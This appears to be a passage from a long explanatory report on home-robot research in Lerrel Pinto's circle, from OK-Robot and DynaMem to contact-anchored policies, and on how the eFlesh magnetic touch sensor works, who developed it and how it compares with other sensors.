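Two months later, Pinto's group tried to avoid doing any training of its own. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) connected models that other researchers had already trained on public data. The system accepts commands such as "pick up the blue cup and drop it in the sink".

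A person first scans the room with an iPhone, which takes less than a minute. Software finds the objects in each frame and encodes them with CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a matching phrase similar codes. The software divides the room into cubes 5 centimetres wide and stores the average code *f* of the contents of each occupied cube. To find "the blue cup", it encodes the phrase as *q* and looks for the cube with the largest product q·f.

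The robot then has to choose where to stand. If it stops too far away, it can't reach the cup, and if it stops too close, the arm has no room to move. The software looks for the spot with the lowest score:

score = d + 8 × max(40 − d, 0) + a penalty for nearby obstacles,

where d is the distance to the object. The paper gives no unit, but centimetres would suit the robot's reach. Ignoring obstacles, a spot 60 centimetres away scores 60 and a spot 40 centimetres away scores 40. At 30 centimetres, the score jumps to 30 + 8 × 10 = 110, so the robot stops at about 40.

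Once the robot has arrived, a model called AnyGrasp proposes ways to grasp everything in view. Another model outlines the cup, and the software discards every grasp outside the outline. The gripper pauses 20, 8 and 4 centimetres short of the cup to avoid knocking it over. To put the cup down, the robot finds the sink in the same way, holds the gripper 20 centimetres above it and lets go. This works for dropping a sock into a laundry basket, but a china cup would probably break.

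The team made 171 attempts in ten homes. OK-Robot succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time in rooms as the team found them and 82.4 per cent after two rounds of tidying.

| Cause of failure | Room as found | After one tidy | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or reaching the object | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Picking it up | 25% | 16% | 13% |

Besides tidying, the team dropped objects with ambiguous names and moved others to places the robot could reach, so part of the improvement came from easier requests.

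The most common cause of failure was the map returning the wrong object, which happened in 9.3 per cent of attempts. Small changes in wording could affect whether the robot found an object. It found a "grey eyeglass box" but not a "grey eye glass box". Poor grasps caused another 8.0 per cent of attempts to fail, and hardware problems caused 7.5 per cent to fail. The arm could lift only one kilogram at full reach, so a full bottle of washing-up liquid was too heavy.

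OK-Robot couldn't tell when a step had gone wrong, so one error ruined the whole job. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a system can work less than 60 per cent of the time even when each of its parts works 80 per cent of the time. With three such parts, the system would work about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³).

### When somebody moves the cup

OK-Robot's map also stayed the same after the first scan, so if somebody moved the cup from the table to the worktop, the robot would still go to the table. In *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the robot built the map itself and corrected it as it moved.

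Adding a new object is simple, but to remove an old one, the software has to check whether the camera can see through the place where the object should be. Suppose the map has a cup 1.2 metres ahead, but the camera now measures 1.8 metres to the nearest surface in that direction. The cup must have gone, so the software deletes its cubes. It does this only within 2 metres because distance readings further away are unreliable.

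DynaMem can also report that an object is missing. OK-Robot always went to the best match, so if a requested red cup was missing, it could go to a blue one. DynaMem finds the latest image of the matching place and uses a second model to check whether the object is there. If it isn't, the robot explores, and it can prioritize the places it has gone longest without seeing.

The team moved objects around in three rooms and made 30 requests. DynaMem completed 70 per cent of them and OK-Robot 30 per cent. More than half of OK-Robot's attempts failed because it couldn't find an object that had moved, compared with 6.7 per cent of DynaMem's.

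In two New York apartments, DynaMem succeeded in 9 of 17 attempts. Navigation caused four of the eight failures, including two in which the robot went to a poor spot for reaching the object. Three others came from handling the object and one from putting it down. Finding objects was probably no longer the main weakness. In a separate test on recorded scenes, the best version of DynaMem located 74.5 per cent of objects correctly, while five people averaged 81.9 per cent.

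### One policy for each skill

OK-Robot and DynaMem could pick things up and drop them, but they couldn't open a cupboard. Dobb-E could, after five minutes of demonstrations in the same home. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) wanted policies that could open a new cupboard without further training (zero-shot). They trained each policy on only one skill, in many places.

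The five skills were opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, taking a tissue from a box, picking up a paper bag and standing a fallen bottle upright. For most of them, people used an improved Stick to record about 1,000 demonstrations in about 40 places, including home goods stores. The policy first learns a vocabulary of typical movements from the recordings, then predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. This lets it choose one way of doing a task instead of averaging several.

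The choice of algorithm made less difference than the data. Simple behaviour cloning and ACT, the method used in Open-TeleVision, performed nearly as well. To test the effect of variety, Etukuru and colleagues compared two sets of demonstrations of equal size, one with about 25 from each of many places and the other with about 200 from each of five or six. Both sets worked well for doors, but performance fell by 50 per cent with the less varied set when the task was standing bottles upright, where the objects and surroundings varied more. A team with a fixed budget should therefore visit more homes instead of recording longer in each.

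The policies succeeded in 74.4 per cent of first attempts in 25 new places. The team then used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to check images from the robot's camera after each attempt. If GPT-4o classified an attempt as a failure, the robot returned to its starting position and tried again, up to ten times. This raised success to 90 per cent. When the robot succeeded, it needed 1.31 tries on average.

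In 4.8 per cent of runs, GPT-4o's check wrongly classified a failure as a success, so the robot stopped too early. These runs made up about half of the remaining failures.

Someone still had to put the robot in front of the right door. Its gripper couldn't turn round knobs, and the robot could retry only if the failed attempt had left things mostly unchanged.

### Chores with several steps

A 90 per cent success rate at a task such as opening a door is low when that task is one step of a longer chore. Suppose that putting away a cup takes ten steps, such as finding the cup, grasping it, carrying it to the cupboard and opening the door. If each step works 90 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the robot completes the chore about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish nine chores out of ten, it needs a success rate of almost 99 per cent at every step.

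Retries can close much of this gap. If a step works with probability p and the robot may try once more after a failure, its chance of success becomes

p + (1 − p)p = 1 − (1 − p)².

With p at 0.9, that is 0.99 per step and about 90 per cent for all ten. But this assumes that the robot notices every failure. If the check wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed tries, the chance with one retry is p + (1 − p)(1 − f)p. With unlimited retries it is

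p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the tries were independent, the results for Robot Utility Models suggest that GPT-4o accepted about one in seven failed tries as successes. The table applies this rate to a chore with ten steps.

| | Each try works 74.4% of the time | Each try works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 5% | 35% |
| One retry, perfect check | 51% | 90% |
| One retry, check accepts one failure in seven | 38% | 79% |
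| Unlimited retries, same imperfect check | 62% | 85% |

If each try works 90 per cent of the time, a single retry with a perfect check does better than unlimited retries with the imperfect one. Improving the check can therefore help a fairly reliable policy more than allowing more attempts. If each try works only 74.4 per cent of the time, the extra attempts matter more. Real robots would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because a robot that has failed at an awkward door is likely to fail there again, and one that has dropped a glass can't retry. For a single skill that works 74.4 per cent of the time, the formula predicts 95 per cent success, but Etukuru and colleagues measured 90.

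When the AI company Anthropic tested this kind of supervision, newer language models were better at recognising when a robot policy's proposed action would fail. Overall, a supervised policy still did slightly worse than the same policy alone, because the supervisor sometimes interfered with good actions. But the strongest models helped on tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

### Showing the robot where to touch

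In February 2026, while Pinto was running ARI, his group published *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to Robot Utility Models. The paper lists New York University as Pinto's only employer. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues argued that a written instruction is too vague to guide a gripper, and gave the policy a point in space where it should touch the object.

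The training recordings supply this point without anyone having to mark it. In demonstrations of picking up and opening, the moment of contact is when the gripper stops closing, and the point is midway between its fingers. The software then works out where the same point was in every earlier image:

pₜ = Aₜ⁻¹ A_c p_c

Here p_c is the point as measured from the camera at the moment of contact, and A_c and Aₜ are the camera's positions at that moment and at time t. If a handle is 20 centimetres ahead of the camera at contact, it was 30 centimetres ahead when the camera was 10 centimetres further back.

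When the robot is working, a person can tap the object on a screen, or a vision-language model can point to it. The two methods gave almost the same success rates. The team trained the three policies on 20,365 demonstrations from 424 places, totaling only 23 hours. They tested the policies on a Stretch robot with unfamiliar objects and furniture.

| Skill | Success on first try | Success with up to ten retries |
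|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 83% | 90% |
| Open a door or drawer | 81% | 91% |
| Close a door or drawer | 96% | 98% |

Without the contact point, success at closing fell from 96 to 58 per cent. On another robot arm, the policy picked up objects 81 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for π0.5, a much larger vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. However, the two models used different grippers and cameras, and π0.5 can attempt many tasks for which Cui and colleagues have no policy.

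They also had a language model call the three skills in sequence, while scripts controlled the driving and dropping. The robot cleared a table into a bin in all ten trials. Fetching a bag of coffee beans from a closed cabinet was harder. The robot opened the cabinet ten times, picked up and put down the bag seven times, and closed the door six times.

If the steps were independent, the success rates in the table would predict about 80 per cent success on the coffee task, but the robot achieved 60 per cent. A robot with an 80 per cent chance of success would succeed six times or fewer in about one in eight sets of ten trials, so the gap could be luck. But the causes of failure suggest that the steps affected one another. In most failures, the robot opened the door only partway, the check accepted this as a success, and the robot then hit the door when it reached for the bag.

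### Wheels and grippers

Researchers at Meta co-wrote the papers on Dobb-E, OK-Robot, DynaMem and Robot Utility Models, so the company was already familiar with this work when it bought ARI. But these systems all ran on wheeled robots with two-fingered grippers rather than on humanoids, so the robots didn't have to balance or coordinate several fingers.

In February 2026, Pinto's group also released plans for a robot of its own, and it too had wheels. Anjaria, Erciyes and colleagues (2026), in *YOR*, mounted two arms on a lifting column designed for standing desks. The robot's parts cost about $9,250. They wrote that humanoids were less practical for large-scale research because reliable walking and whole-body control were still unsolved. Pinto co-wrote the paper while running a company that made software for humanoids. The two positions are compatible because a cheap research robot and a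 commercial product have different purposes, and people argue for humanoid bodies on other grounds.

A person controlled YOR while it loaded a dishwasher and watered plants. The only task it learned to do by itself, from 100 demonstrations, was to pick up a large cardboard box with both arms, drive around an obstacle and put the box in a recycling bin.

Some of the group's home skills could in principle transfer to a humanoid. The policy from Cui and colleagues outputs gripper movements rather than joint movements, and it succeeded 70 to 83 per cent of the time on three other arms. But those arms had fixed bases. A humanoid's wrist errors reached several centimetres in Mobile-TeleVision, which could make it miss a drawer handle.

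### Household robots in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, an evaluation for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded the best robots of any shape on six household tasks in February 2026. Their five grades run from "early research stage" to "production deployment". No household task reached the top two grades.

| Task | Grade | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | No commercial use with mixed clothing |
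| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Often fails on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded and started a dishwasher | No robot has done the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building by lift | No robot has removed and closed the bag |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A humanoid used a watering can | Spilled water and poured it on leaves |
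| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills, such as frying meat | No complete pasta dish or salad |

The results for laundry and bedrooms came from Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0.5. It trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes the model did almost as well as one trained in those new homes. This supports the finding by Etukuru and colleagues that variety matters, but Physical Intelligence used one general model instead of a separate policy for each skill.

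Researchers still disagree about which of these approaches is better. Rivière and Denain cite a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, in which a general model matched or beat single-task policies on nearly all tasks. Toyota's general model had extra training on each task, while Cui and colleagues tested π0.5 in their own laboratory without that training. Both results can be right if general models are a good starting point but still need some local data to work well.

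Robots have succeeded commercially at simpler, more uniform jobs such as folding towels, which vary much less than the contents of a family's laundry basket. Robots made by DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard.

Demonstrations can also make robots look more reliable than they are. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges describes how Physical Intelligence completed tasks such as using a key within months, with robots that had only cameras. He had expected those tasks to need force sensors. But according to Rivière and Denain, the average success rate on these challenges was about 52 per cent. The company had collected up to nine hours of data for most of the tasks, and it did not show the robot using the key in other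 locks.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its 88 per cent figure from Stanford's AI Index. That figure is an average that depends heavily on which tasks it includes, so it doesn't contradict a 90 per cent success rate at opening drawers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

Results in simulated homes improved quickly later in the year. In March, *MolmoB0T* (2026) reported success rates in unfamiliar surroundings ranging from 22.5 per cent for putting an object into a container to 70.2 per cent for opening a door. By November, general-purpose language models could control simulated robots through software tools without a policy trained for the robot. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that completed 73.2 per cent of attempts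 at 50 tasks in unfamiliar kitchens. It scored 92.2 per cent on familiar single-step tasks but 57.5 per cent on new tasks with several steps. Another system, in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), reached 96.0 per cent on two household tasks that involved moving around. These tests used different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable.

A robot's choice of where to stand, which caused some of DynaMem's failures, still makes a large difference. *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a robot that estimates how likely its existing policy is to succeed from different positions before it starts work. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, it succeeded at 47.0 per cent of tasks involving doors and similar moving parts, compared with 19.2 per cent when the same policy started from wherever the robot happened to be.

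There is less evidence from physical robots. In *MAESTRO* (2025), a language model wrote programs for a four-legged robot with wheels and an arm, and the team tested the robot five times on each of four tasks. It made less progress on the longer tasks, although a stored map of the objects helped considerably, as it had in OK-Robot. Most of the remaining failures happened while the robot was carrying out a movement the language model had chosen.

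## How does the eFlesh touch sensor work, and whose was it?

eFlesh is a soft sensor that gives a robot's fingertips a sense of touch for jobs like pushing a plug into a socket. A person can feel whether the pins are in the holes, but a robot's camera shows only the back of the plug and the gripper holding it. Pinto's group at NYU published eFlesh in June 2025, a month or two after ARI began. When Meta bought ARI, at least one news report credited the sensor to ARI. If that were right, eFlesh would be the only ARI technology that outsiders could examine.

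### A university project

The Next Web's *Meta missed mobile. It is building the operating system for humanoids* reported, without giving a source, that ARI had developed the sensor. *eFlesh* (Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that NYU developed it, since it lists the university as the only employer of all six authors. Their funding came from Honda, Microsoft, Hyundai, the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and Pinto also had fellowships from the Sloan and Packard foundations. The paper declares no competing interests, although Pinto had co-founded ARI by then. So either ARI had no stake in the sensor, or the authors didn't regard its stake as a conflict.

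According to the paper, Pinto and Venkatesh Pattabiraman conceived the project, and Pattabiraman led it and built the prototypes. Raunaq Bhirangi, then a postdoctoral researcher with Pinto, led the writing, and the other three authors contributed their knowledge of printed structures. The design files and code are in New York University's public *eFlesh* repository, which doesn't mention ARI.

The dates also make it unlikely that ARI developed the sensor, because its staff would have had to design it, test it and record 140 robot demonstrations in the few weeks before the paper appeared.

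Other reports of the sale don't mention a sensor. Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE described ARI as a developer of AI models or software. In May 2026, the month of the sale, Wang's university group published *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of touch sensors that included eFlesh. *TacO* calls eFlesh an open-source sensor, cites the NYU paper and thanks Pattabiraman for discussions and sensor samples. It doesn't credit ARI, although Wang co-founded the company.

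Pinto is the only one of the six authors with a documented role at ARI. Bhirangi went to a different company. Bhirangi's home page mentions "a new company in AI/robotics", and the newsletter Stealth Startup Spy identifies Bhirangi as co-founder and chief executive of Index Robotics, a five-person New York start-up. In its job advertisement *Robotics/ML Engineer* (2026), Index Robotics argues that dexterity needs more than vision and says it designs its own hardware. That is closer to the work on eFlesh than anything ARI said about itself, though the advertisement doesn't mention the sensor either.

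Research on magnetic touch sensing also continued at NYU while ARI was in business. Joshi, a research assistant in Pinto's laboratory, was developing a new magnetic touch sensor (Joshi, 2025). The Next Web probably mistook Pinto's university work for the company's. ARI may still have used eFlesh, since the designs were free to download, but no public document shows that it used, licensed or improved the sensor.

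### From a dent to fifteen numbers

The standard eFlesh sensor is a block of flexible plastic 40 millimetres square and 24 millimetres thick. The plastic forms a lattice of thin beams, with four small magnets in the middle layer. A circuit board underneath has five magnetometers, chips that each measure the strength of the magnetic field in three directions, for a total of 15 readings. When something presses on the block, the lattice deforms, the magnets move and the readings change.

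A small magnet behaves approximately like a dipole, the simplest kind of magnetic source. At a distance z directly below it, the strength of the field is

B = μ₀m / (2πz³),

where m is the strength of the magnet and μ₀ is a physical constant. Because the distance is cubed, even a small movement changes the field a lot. Suppose that a magnet is 12 millimetres above a magnetometer, which reads 100 units. If a finger pushes the magnet down by 1 millimetre, the reading rises to

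100 × (12/11)³ ≈ 130.

Pushing a second millimetre raises the reading to about 173 units. If the magnet started 24 millimetres away, the first reading would be only 12.5 units, and a push of 1 millimetre would add less than 2. The magnets therefore need to be close to the board.

Measuring in three directions lets the sensor distinguish a push from a sideways drag, which engineers call shear. If the magnet in the example moves 1 millimetre sideways instead of down, the vertical reading falls only from 100 to about 98, but the sideways reading goes from zero to about 12. Shear matters to a robot because an object about to slip from its grip first pulls sideways on the fingertips.

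The real block is more complicated. The fields of four magnets overlap at every magnetometer, the magnets can tilt, and each one is almost 10 millimetres wide, which is too large for the formula to be accurate at such a short distance. Pattabiraman and colleagues used a small neural network instead of trying to solve the equations. They pressed on the block in known ways, recorded the 15 changes and trained the network to estimate the position and depth of the contact from them. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units each and takes less than five minutes to train on one graphics card. Separate networks estimate force.

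A robot policy can take the 15 raw numbers from each fingertip as part of its observation and learn what they mean for the task, so it doesn't need any of these estimates.

### Printing the sensor

Making an eFlesh sensor requires a hobbyist's 3D printer, flexible filament, the circuit board and less than $5 worth of magnets. The user starts with a computer model of the part that will sense touch, such as a fingertip or a four-legged robot's foot. Free software fills a box around the model with small lattice cells and trims off everything outside the model. The user then adds pouches for the magnets and a slot for the board.

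The printer pauses just before it covers the pouches so the user can drop in the magnets, then seals them inside. Finally, the user slides the board into its slot. The user's work takes under five minutes, according to Pattabiraman and colleagues, though the printing takes much longer.

Users can also choose how soft the sensor is. Thicker beams make the lattice stiffer, and larger cells make it softer. A soft sensor responds to a lighter touch but reaches the end of its travel sooner, so it can't measure large forces. A standard printer nozzle can't make beams thinner than about 0.4 millimetres.

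The stiffness can also vary within the block. The standard version is twice as stiff in the top layer as in the bottom one, which makes the magnets move further. Suppose the block has only two layers, equally thick, with the magnets between them, and a finger pushes the surface down by 3 millimetres. If both layers are equally stiff, each shrinks by 1.5 millimetres, so the magnets drop by 1.5 millimetres. If the upper layer is twice as stiff, it shrinks by 1 millimetre and the lower layer by 2, so the magnets drop by 2 millimetres. The reading in the earlier example then rises by 73 units instead of 49.

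Pattabiraman and colleagues measured the smallest force that each version could detect, counting a force as detected when its signal was six times as large as the typical noise at rest. The graded block detected 0.04 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4-gram object. The limit was 0.23 newtons for a much stiffer block and 0.64 for AnySkin, the group's previous sensor.

The stiffness settings are only approximate. The method for designing the lattice assumes small compressions, but a touch sensor has to compress a lot, and the magnets and their pouches make the block stiffer than the software predicts. Still, blocks with a higher setting were stiffer in the team's tests.

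### Other magnets nearby

A magnetometer picks up the magnetic field of a nearby phone as well as the fields of the sensor's own magnets, and can't separate them. To measure this interference, Pattabiraman and colleagues moved an iPhone, an AirPods case, pliers, scissors and other household objects around the sensor. The largest false signal was smaller than the signal from pressing the surface down by 1 millimetre.

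A second eFlesh sensor was a bigger problem. When all the magnets had the same pole facing up, a neighbouring sensor could produce a false signal as large as a press to half the sensor's full depth. A hand with a sensor on every fingertip would be hard to use if closing the fingers registered as touch.

The solution was to turn half of the magnets over, so that north and south poles alternate. From far away, the magnets are all at nearly the same distance, so their opposite fields almost cancel. A magnetometer just below the block is much closer to one magnet than to the others, so that magnet's field still dominates. If four equal magnets sit in a square with alternating poles, their combined field at long range weakens with the fifth power of distance instead of the third. Doubling the distance then cuts the field to 1/32, compared with 1/8 when the poles all point the same way.

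The alternating pattern made the stray field at the surface of the block about a hundred times weaker. The false signal from a neighbouring sensor fell to the equivalent of less than 0.2 newtons. With AnySkin, by contrast, the largest false signal from a neighbour was more than 20 times as large as the strongest signal that touch could produce.

The remaining interference can produce a false signal of nearly 0.2 newtons, several times the lightest touch that the most sensitive block can detect, so a robot handling something delicate could still mistake interference from a neighbouring finger for contact. The household objects named in the paper also don't include an electric motor, although many robot hands have motors within a few centimetres of the fingertips.

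### Accuracy on the bench

To measure accuracy, the team used a robot arm to press on the sensor in controlled ways. The table lists root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object.

| Quantity | How the team tested it | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of contact | Rounded tip pressed on a grid of points 1 mm apart | 30 × 30 mm | 0.5 mm |
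| Depth of contact | Same presses | 0.2–4.2 mm | 0.16 mm |
| Downward force | Flat plate pressed on the sensor, with a weighing scale underneath | 0–30 N | 0.27 N |
| Sideways force | Foam stick held between two sensors and pressed against a scale | 0–17.5 N | 0.12 N |

For the position test, the arm went over the whole grid five times and recorded 4,500 presses. The team trained the network on the first four passes and tested it on the fifth. This is harder than testing on presses chosen at random from all five, because soft sensors' readings drift as the material settles. A random choice would have given an error of 0.4 millimetres instead of 0.5. For force, the team also tested on the later recordings.

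An error of half a millimetre is impressive for a block with only five magnetometers, but the test was easier than real use because every test press was at a grid point where the network had already trained, with the same rounded tip. A robot will touch edges, corners and flat surfaces in places between those points. The team also appears to have done these tests with every north pole facing up, since the paper describes making the standard block that way. The paper gives no separate accuracy figures for the alternating pattern.

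Soft sensors wear out, so a replacement needs to give the same readings as the original. Otherwise, a policy trained with one sensor might fail with the next, and laboratories couldn't pool their recordings. Pattabiraman and colleagues made three blocks separately and pressed on each with increasing force. The signals varied between blocks by less than 5 per cent. At worst, the spread was equivalent to a little under 1 newton, several times the error in measuring force with a single block.

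To detect slip, they put eFlesh on the gripper of a Stretch robot. A person gently tugged the object it held for a second or two, and someone later watched a video to label the recording "force" or "no-force". The team took three measurements of the signal, including how much it varied over a short period, and used them to train a linear classifier. The classifier adds up the measurements with different weights and checks whether the total passes a threshold. After training on 30 everyday objects, it was right 95 per cent of the time on 20 new ones.

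Going by the labels, the classifier detects a pull on the object, whether or not the object has started to slip. This may be more useful to a robot than detecting only slip, because it leaves time to tighten the grip. But the team tested only slow tugs by a person, and a heavy bottle sliding under its own weight or a bump against a cupboard door might produce a different signal.

### Four tasks with and without touch

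The most important test was whether the sensor improved a robot's performance. The team put eFlesh on both fingertips of an xArm and used Open Teach, the group's headset system, to record 24 to 48 demonstrations of each of four tasks. For each task, they used behaviour cloning to train two policies, one using images from four cameras and the other using those images plus the touch readings. They tested each policy 30 times.

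| Task | Demonstrations | Successes with cameras only | Successes with cameras and eFlesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB cable | 36 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Insert a plug into a power strip | 48 | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Erase a whiteboard | 24 | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Swipe a credit card | 32 | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All four | 140 | 50% | 91% |

The paper describes this as an improvement of 40 or 41 per cent, but the success rate rose by 41 percentage points, from 50 to 91 per cent, which is a relative gain of about 82 per cent. The camera-only policies failed in 60 of 120 attempts, and the policies with touch failed in 11.

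The two kinds of policy also failed differently. With cameras alone, the robot tended to push down as soon as the plug touched anything, whether or not the pins were over the holes. With touch, it learned to feel around for the right position before pushing. Its most common mistake was then to push when the pins had caught in the ground-pin hole, which presumably feels much like the right one. On the whiteboard, the robot with only cameras sometimes started wiping before the eraser reached the board, or kept pressing after contact. With touch, it moved down until it met firm resistance and then wiped.

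These results are strong evidence that touch helps with the last few millimetres of a task, the part that Crance said ARI focused on. But each attempt began with the object already in the gripper, and the sockets and the whiteboard were fixed in place, so the robot didn't have to find the power strip behind a sofa or pick up the cable. Each policy also learned only one task, with one USB socket or one card reader.

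### ReSkin and AnySkin

eFlesh is the third in a line of magnetic sensors, and Meta was involved from the start. In 2021, researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University released ReSkin, a soft rubbery sheet with magnetic particles mixed into it. Bhirangi, Hellebrekers and colleagues (2021), in *ReSkin*, designed it so that the electronics and the soft part would be separate. The magnetic field passes through the gap between them, so no wires have to connect the skin to the board. A worn skin can be peeled off and replaced without touching the electronics. Another of its inventors was Abhinav Gupta, with whom Pinto had built the grasping robot in 2015.

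According to Carnegie Mellon University, ReSkin was 2 to 3 millimetres thick, lasted for more than 50,000 touches and cost less than $6 each in batches of 100. But no two skins were identical, since the particles don't settle in exactly the same way each time. Meta AI's *ReSkin* announcement describes a learning algorithm that helped calibrate each sensor automatically, so researchers could share data between sensors.

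AnySkin followed in 2024, when Bhirangi was at NYU with Pinto. It is also a replaceable magnetic skin. *TacGELLO*, a 2026 paper on a remote-control handle, describes it as a magnetised rubber layer over five three-axis magnetometers. Pattabiraman and colleagues say its main drawbacks are interference and the special equipment needed to magnetise the particles.

eFlesh replaces the particles with ordinary magnets, which come from the factory already magnetised. Their fields are strong enough to reach a circuit board further from the surface, which leaves room for a deep, soft lattice. eFlesh uses the same circuit boards as the two earlier sensors. The disadvantage is that it is bulkier. The standard block is at least eight times as thick as ReSkin, although the group used magnets half the size for fingertips.

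The idea of adjusting a magnetic sensor to suit its job is older than any of these three. *A Tunable Magnet-based Tactile Sensor Framework* (Harber, Schindewolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general method for designing sensors from magnets and rubber, with automatic calibration. eFlesh's main contribution was making such sensors easy to print in different shapes.

This history makes it less likely that Meta bought ARI for the sensor. Meta had helped invent ReSkin, and Bhirangi had led work on touch there as a visiting researcher. The eFlesh designs were also free.

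### Magnets compared with cameras

Meta has also backed a different kind of touch sensor, with a small camera inside the fingertip. In DIGIT, an early example, an object presses on a soft gel and changes the colours in the camera's image (All About Circuits). In 2024, Meta and the sensor company GelSight released a newer fingertip, Digit 360 (The Robot Report, *GelSight, Meta AI release Digit 360 tactile sensor for robotic fingers*, 2024).

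A camera gives a far more detailed picture of the contact than five magnetometers can, and could show the threads on a screw, for example. But the lens has to be some distance from the gel to focus, so the fingertip is rigid and fairly bulky, and a new shape requires a new optical design.

Zorin and colleagues, a team from Wang's group and its partners at Carnegie Mellon and Seoul National University, tested how much this detail helps a robot. For each of six touch sensors, including eFlesh and Daimon, a commercial sensor with a camera inside, they trained one policy that used the sensor's readings and one that ignored them. In one task, a robot moved a can that was either empty or full of marbles. In another, it turned a container on a table without lifting it.

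| | eFlesh | Daimon |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $35 | $965 |
| Detail | 5 measuring points | 320 × 240 pixels |
| Average response time | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |
| Moving a can, cameras only | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Moving a can, with touch | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Turning a container, cameras only | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Turning a container, with touch | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The cheaper sensor did at least as well on both tasks when the policy used touch. With so few attempts, the small differences could be luck, but there is no sign that Daimon's extra detail helped. Zorin and colleagues note that the tasks were fairly coarse and that a detailed image of the contact might matter more for delicate work with several fingers.

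They also repeated a test from the NYU paper with different equipment. A robot with eFlesh had to push a plug into a socket. It succeeded three times out of ten when its policy didn't use the sensor and seven out of ten when it did. That gain of 40 percentage points is close to the 47 points that the NYU team measured for its own plug. A $27 contact microphone, which picks up vibrations, did just as well, rising from two successes to seven, so eFlesh is not the only cheap sensor that works for this task.

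The sideways readings from eFlesh were the most useful for turning the container. A policy that received only those readings succeeded nine times out of ten, while one that received only the downward readings succeeded seven times. This supports the decision to measure in three directions.

A touch sensor also changes how well a robot grips, even if its signals aren't used. eFlesh, Daimon and the microphone had soft, grippy surfaces, while two of the other sensors were slippery. Among policies that ignored touch, those with grippy sensors moved the can successfully 81 per cent of the time and those with slippery ones 62.5 per cent. In the turning task, the slippery surface did better because the container had to slide a little. Comparing a robot with a touch sensor to one with bare metal fingers may therefore measure the effect of the rubber surface as well as the sensing. Zorin and colleagues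 avoided this by leaving the sensor in place for both policies.

Their study isn't fully independent of the NYU team. Besides Wang's connection to Pinto through ARI and the samples Pattabiraman provided, lead author Anya Zorin had given feedback on the eFlesh paper. But they reported a weakness that might matter in daily use. When a motor pressed on each sensor 60 times in an hour, eFlesh's readings drifted steadily. They thought a different lattice might fix this.

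### Beyond the laboratory

Drift is a problem for a robot that has to work all day. A policy that learned to stop pushing at a certain reading may stop too early or too late once the readings have shifted. The NYU tests allowed for some drift by using later recordings, but they didn't cover weeks of use on a single sensor.

Pattabiraman and colleagues also warn that eFlesh may not work well in strong magnetic fields, such as those near power equipment or in server rooms, and they planned to look into shielding. What ARI called "high-value labor markets" could include factories with a lot of electrical machinery, where an ARI robot with these fingertips might have needed that shielding.

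The design software works only with convex shapes, which have no hollows. If a user gives it the shape of a cupped palm, it fills in the hollow. A hand could still have separate pads on the palm and each part of the fingers, but every pad would need its own magnets, circuit board and wiring.

Pattabiraman and colleagues hoped to collect touch data in many homes, as Pinto's group had done with camera images for Dobb-E and Robot Utility Models. Cheap, consistent sensors would be most valuable for this kind of collection, because recordings from hundreds of them could be used to train a single policy. The 140 demonstrations in their paper all came from one laboratory setup.

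There are few signs so far that others have adopted eFlesh. In 2025, a hobbyist called mhered planned to fit it to a low-cost robot arm but had not posted any results. Several research groups have chosen other sensors for similar work. *Visible Touch* (2026) describes a magnetic sensor that is only 4 millimetres thick and has nine measuring points on each finger. *LuxTac* (2026) presents an open-source alternative that uses light and also measures force in three directions, although its policies didn't yet use the sideways readings. The robot in *TacGELLO* (2026) had the older AnySkin on its fingertips, and a signal at the remote control's trigger alerted the operator when the gripper had touched something.

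## What does touch add to a robot hand?

On the four tasks in the eFlesh paper, touch raised a two-fingered gripper's average success rate from 50 to 91 per cent. A hand with four or five fingers can also turn an object over in its palm, but it has many more contacts to control, and its fingers hide much of the object from the camera. Wang's and Pinto's groups both published work on this problem from 2023 onwards, with Wang's group training hands in simulation and Pinto's training them on physical robots.

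### What a camera misses

Suppose a robot picks up a cup by its sides. As the fingers close, they cover the places where they touch it, so the camera can't show whether every finger has made contact. It also can't show how hard they are pressing. If two fingers hold a cup of mass m, friction has to carry its weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / (2μ),

where μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram cup with μ at 0.5, that is 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it is 7.4 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. The wet cup may look almost the same as the dry one. If the grip is too weak, the first sign is a tiny slip underneath the fingers, where the camera can't see it.

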